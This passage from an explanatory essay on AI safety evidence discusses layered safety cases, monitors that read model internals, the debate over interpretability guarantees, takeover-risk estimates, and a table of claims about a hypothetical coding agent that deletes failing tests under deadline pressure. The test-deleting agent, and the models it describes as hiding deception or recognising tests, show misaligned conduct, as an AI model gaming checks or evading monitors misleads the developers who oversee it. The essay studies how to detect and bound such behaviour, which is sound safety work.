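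In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) explains why he came back to lead ARC. He thinks it very likely that every pattern in a computation has a good explanation, but he gives less than a 50% chance that explanations are about as easy to find as the patterns themselves. He gives about a 10% chance that ARC's researchers will reach their most ambitious goals before AI overtakes them.

### Safety cases with several layers

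Developers who need to release a model now can combine partial evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A map of dispositions can be part of that evidence. For the coding agent, the map might show that deadlines and failing tests together lead to deletions. The developer could then add a filter that holds deletions for review, a probe for signs of sabotage, and a second model that reads the agent's actions.

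Suppose these layers miss 10%, 20% and 30% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, 0.6% of harmful actions get past all three. If every action that the best layer misses also gets past the other two, the figure is 10%. Google DeepMind values interpretability partly because it should fail for different reasons than other methods do. Monitors that read a model's internals can also fail under adversarial pressure, so a safety case shouldn't rest on one of them.

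Some layers support a claim about every context. If the agent works on a copy of the code and has no access to the original, it can't delete the original, whatever it reads. We can conclude this from the access controls without knowing the agent's dispositions. But controls also fail, as the misconfigured network did in Anthropic's hacking exercises.

### The dispute over giving up guarantees

Google DeepMind describes its aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Its researchers want enough evidence to judge one hypothesis about one harmful action, because they think interpretability is good at producing insights but not at being complete or precise. Judging one hypothesis is much easier than ruling out all harmful behaviour, but the judgement can still be wrong, as Anthropic's withdrawn judgement about its hacking incidents shows.

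Nanda told Wiblin that people shouldn't expect robust guarantees from any field of safety research, but he thinks that finding deceptive AI "mediumly reliably" would still be very valuable as one of several safeguards. Wiblin's summary of their conversation suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help. That would be excellent for explaining ordinary behaviour, but it is less reassuring about a model that hides something because, as Wiblin put it to Nanda, the deception could be in the part nobody understands.

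Critics reply that much of the field has given up. One, responding to Google DeepMind's change of course, wrote that many safety researchers now look for cheap measures that companies might adopt, rather than anything that could solve the problem. He worried that newcomers would abandon the goal of deep understanding before they learned what it was. He considered Google DeepMind's approach more principled than most of this work, but still a step in the same direction. Another critic argues that judging interpretability by practical results will favour whatever beats simpler methods, even if it doesn't help anyone understand how models work.

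Defenders answer that they chose partial methods because they expect these methods to reduce risk substantially. One of them wrote that nearly all progress comes in small steps, so people who think small steps can succeed should usually prefer them. The dispute was prominent enough in 2026 that Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed a conference programme around it in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*.

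Much depends on whether partial methods keep working as models improve. Christiano guesses there is a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In that case, partial methods would gain months or years, and somebody would need to have another approach well under way. He also thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but developers will apply them too poorly to prevent a takeover. A commenter found even this too generous, arguing that most alignment work on current models is ordinary reinforcement learning and that the recent hacking incidents occurred at similar rates in models whose developers had made very different efforts.

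Going by Christiano's numbers, both partial methods and the search for guarantees are worth pursuing. Developers can reasonably stop waiting for guarantees, because nobody can provide one for any language model in use. But abandoning the search would be a mistake, because partial methods are weakest against a capable model that hides its intentions, which is the case guarantees were meant to cover.

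### Claims that a map can support

For the coding agent, a good map could support these claims, from strongest to weakest:

| Claim | What supports it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes failing tests in some contexts | Recorded cases | Certain for this version of the agent |
| A deadline makes deletion more likely | Many runs that differ only in the deadline | Strong in contexts like those tested |
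| A particular internal signal carries the effect | Blocking and adding the signal, with random signals for comparison | Fairly strong, though the signal's label may be wrong |
| The agent deletes tests in about 1% of conversations | A large random sample of real use | Good until the users, tools or model change |
| Catastrophic actions occur in fewer than 3 in 10,000 conversations | 10,000 clean tests drawn from real use | 95% confidence, if the agent can't recognise the tests and its use doesn't change |
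| The agent has no serious hidden tendency | Clean audits by methods with a known success rate | Weak |
| No context leads the agent to a catastrophe | Nothing in the map | None without outside limits on what the agent can do |

A clean audit gives some evidence even for the claim about hidden tendencies. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has a serious hidden flaw, and the audit detects such flaws 60% of the time with no false alarms. After a clean result, the chance of a flaw is 0.04/0.94, or about 4%. A second clean audit would lower it to under 2% if its misses were independent of the first audit's, but an audit with the same tools will tend to miss the same flaws. The 60% would also have to be measured on planted flaws, which may be a poor guide to natural ones.
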